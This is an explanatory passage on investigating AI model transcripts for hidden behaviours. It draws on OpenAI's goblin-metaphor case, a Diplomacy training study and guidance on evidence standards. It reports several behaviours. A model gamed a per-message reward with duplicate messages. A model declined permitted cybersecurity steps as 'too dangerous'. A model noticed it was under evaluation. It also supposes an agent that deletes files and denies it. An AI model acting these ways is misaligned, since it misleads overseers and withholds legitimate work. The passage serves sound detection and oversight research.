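Outsiders can measure such trends but usually can't explain them, whereas OpenAI traced a habit of its own models back to training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. No evaluation score or training metric had shown a problem, and a single goblin in an answer looked harmless. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the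 launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

That concentration pointed to the training for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that it had unknowingly given high rewards for creature metaphors there. The habit then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. Word counts narrowed the search, but identifying the cause required access to the rewards.

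### A stalled training run

Yan and colleagues investigated a failure in their Diplomacy project. They had trained the player twice, in runs of 25 steps with 128 games each. One run kept improving and the other stalled, but the two earned similar rewards until step 9. For each step, they trained a simple classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game came from. The classifiers scored about 0.8 at step 6 and close to 1 after step 9, on the same scale as CHIVE's predictors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

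The result came from a single feature, whose activity stayed roughly constant in the failing run but diverged sharply in the good run from step 6. The researchers read the passages where it fired and found that it corresponded to correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. The model had learned to use this command in the good run but not in the failing one. This gave the developers a specific problem to fix, which a flat reward curve does not.

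Yan and colleagues also present the feature as an early warning, three steps or 384 games ahead of the rewards, but the evidence for this is weaker. Any two training runs will differ somewhere, so a classifier might also separate two successful runs if only one had adopted royal titles. The researchers knew which run had failed before they examined the features, and they had only one run of each kind. A fair test would use the feature at step 6 to predict the outcome of several new runs.

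A simpler tool might have given the same warning. The game software records every command, so a chart of how often each one appeared at each step could have shown the difference without a reader model. The feature search was useful because nobody had thought to plot that command, but plotting all ten or so takes a few minutes.

### Duplicate messages and diary entries

In the successful run, one feature responded to duplicate messages to other players. The duplicates were easy to explain, because the player earned 0.02 points for each message during movement phases and 1 point for each supply centre it gained. Fifty messages were therefore worth as much as a captured centre, apart from a small bonus. While investigating the duplicates by hand, the researchers noticed that the player had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The features for the two behaviours rose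 and fell together, and a search for matching text confirmed both behaviours.

The text search shows that the duplicates existed. Yan and colleagues also suggest that the habit of exploiting the message reward spread to a similar activity, writing diary entries. That is plausible, but training can also make a model more repetitive in general, which would produce both duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries. Training another player without the message reward would help distinguish these explanations. If the duplicate diary entries persisted, the reward could not be the whole cause.

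### Testing the behaviours on an untrained player

Yan and colleagues then tried to show that their hypotheses were useful for playing the game. A Qwen3 model that had not been trained on Diplomacy played as France, either with the standard instructions alone or with added descriptions of ten behaviours from the successful run, each with three examples. The average score was 43.65 ± 8.06 with the additions and 38.20 ± 2.24 without them, an improvement of 14.2% (reported t = 2.91, p = 0.006).

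These statistics don't fit the experiment as described. The researchers report 20 games, ten in each condition. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each condition has n games, then

t = (43.65 − 38.20) ÷ √(8.06² ÷ n + 2.24² ÷ n)

With n = 10, this gives t = 5.45 ÷ 2.65 = 2.06. The p-value is then about 0.054 in an ordinary t-test and about 0.07 in a version that allows for the very different spreads. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level. With n = 20, the formula gives exactly the reported 2.91, and the reported p-value also fits 20 games per condition. Perhaps the researchers played 40 games and described them wrongly, or entered the wrong number into the calculation. If the ± figures were standard errors rather than standard deviations, t would be only 0.65.

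Even with 40 games, the experiment couldn't show which behaviours helped. The added text included concrete opening moves, such as sending the army in Paris to Burgundy, which alone might improve an untrained player's results. Some examples also contradicted the advice they were meant to illustrate. One example under the heading about bold opening moves recommended safe moves and avoiding early conflict.

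The experiment also doesn't show that one discovery method is better than the other. The paper attributes all ten behaviours to grouped features, but two of them, a focus on opposing Germany and a willingness to take risks, are not on the printed list of feature hypotheses. Both closely match hypotheses on the language-model summariser's list. A better comparison would add equally long instructions with examples from early, unsuccessful games, and would test each behaviour separately.

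### An order of work for 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 transcripts of a new model and no particular suspicion about its behaviour. Before reading any, the investigator should set aside perhaps 3,000 for testing. A behaviour that occurs in one transcript in a thousand has about a 95% chance of appearing among those 3,000. The investigator should also collect an older model's responses to the same prompts where possible, because many habits are visible only by comparison.

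An investigation can start with simple counts. Software can chart response lengths, commands, error messages, repeated passages and common phrases with very little compute. These counts would have exposed the missing command in Diplomacy, the duplicate diary entries and the sevenfold drop in the retrained Qwen model's response length, which the autoencoder method missed.

Next, someone should read a sample of the transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, warn that researchers are often tempted to rush or skip this step. They suggest mixing random transcripts with ones likely to reveal problems, such as runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously fast. In some cases, reading only the start and end is enough. The sample should include what the software sent to the model. In one safety test, error messages contained a folder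 path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated, and researchers noticed this only later.

Dubois and colleagues investigated a model that had scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity exercises. They read some of the failures and found that the model had declined certain steps as "too dangerous". They found a few more cases by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but a manual check showed that the search missed refusals that were worded differently. At that point a language model becomes the better tool, because the investigator knows what to look for but can't list every way of phrasing a refusal.

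Transcript labelling is the sensible first method for open-ended discovery, because a single pass takes little compute and the labels are easy to understand. If the older model's responses are available, paired comparison should come before labelling single responses.

Feature analysis with a reader model is worth adding in a few situations:

- The investigator wants to know which prompts go with which responses, as in the Tulu-3 case.
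- The comparison covers many models or many stages of training.
- The labels so far are all broad, and small verbal habits might matter.
- The same transcripts will have to answer many different questions.

Neel Nanda's experience supports using features at this stage and dropping them later. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than simpler methods once researchers knew which concept they wanted to detect. Nanda's team also tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, then looks for an objective task to test whether a finding is true and useful, and changes direction if there isn't one.

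The investigator can then turn each promising lead into a narrow claim and count how often it holds in the transcripts set aside at the start. If the claim is that something triggers the behaviour, the investigator also needs to test it with new prompts that vary only the suspected trigger.

Investigators usually examine the target model's activations last, because questioning the model and editing its prompts take less preparation and have worked better in most tests. They need the activations when the question concerns something the model may not write down. A perfect record in safety tests, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's, is the clearest warning sign of this. Without access to the weights, investigators can report the behaviour but should not draw conclusions about unwritten motives.

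How much evidence is enough depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence to have before reporting it |
|---|---|
| The model has done this | One transcript that a person has read in full, with its context |
| It does this at a certain rate | A count in transcripts that played no part in the discovery, with a sample of the judge's verdicts checked by hand |
| It does this more than another model | The same prompts for both models, and a check that response length doesn't explain the difference |
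| Something in the prompt triggers it | New prompts that vary only that detail |
| Training on certain data or rewards caused it | A model trained without them, or a direct record of the reward together with a matching pattern in the behaviour |
| An unwritten suspicion or motive caused it | A change in behaviour after steering the target, compared with steering in random directions |

A single transcript can justify a report if the behaviour is serious, such as an agent deleting a user's files and denying it, but one example is almost no evidence of a difference in style.

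The report should also give the number of hypotheses tested, since some false ones will pass by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by that number is a simple correction, though a strict one. For a negative result, the report should give an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If a search finds no case in 3,000 transcripts, the true rate on similar prompts is probably below one in a thousand, provided the search would have recognised the behaviour.
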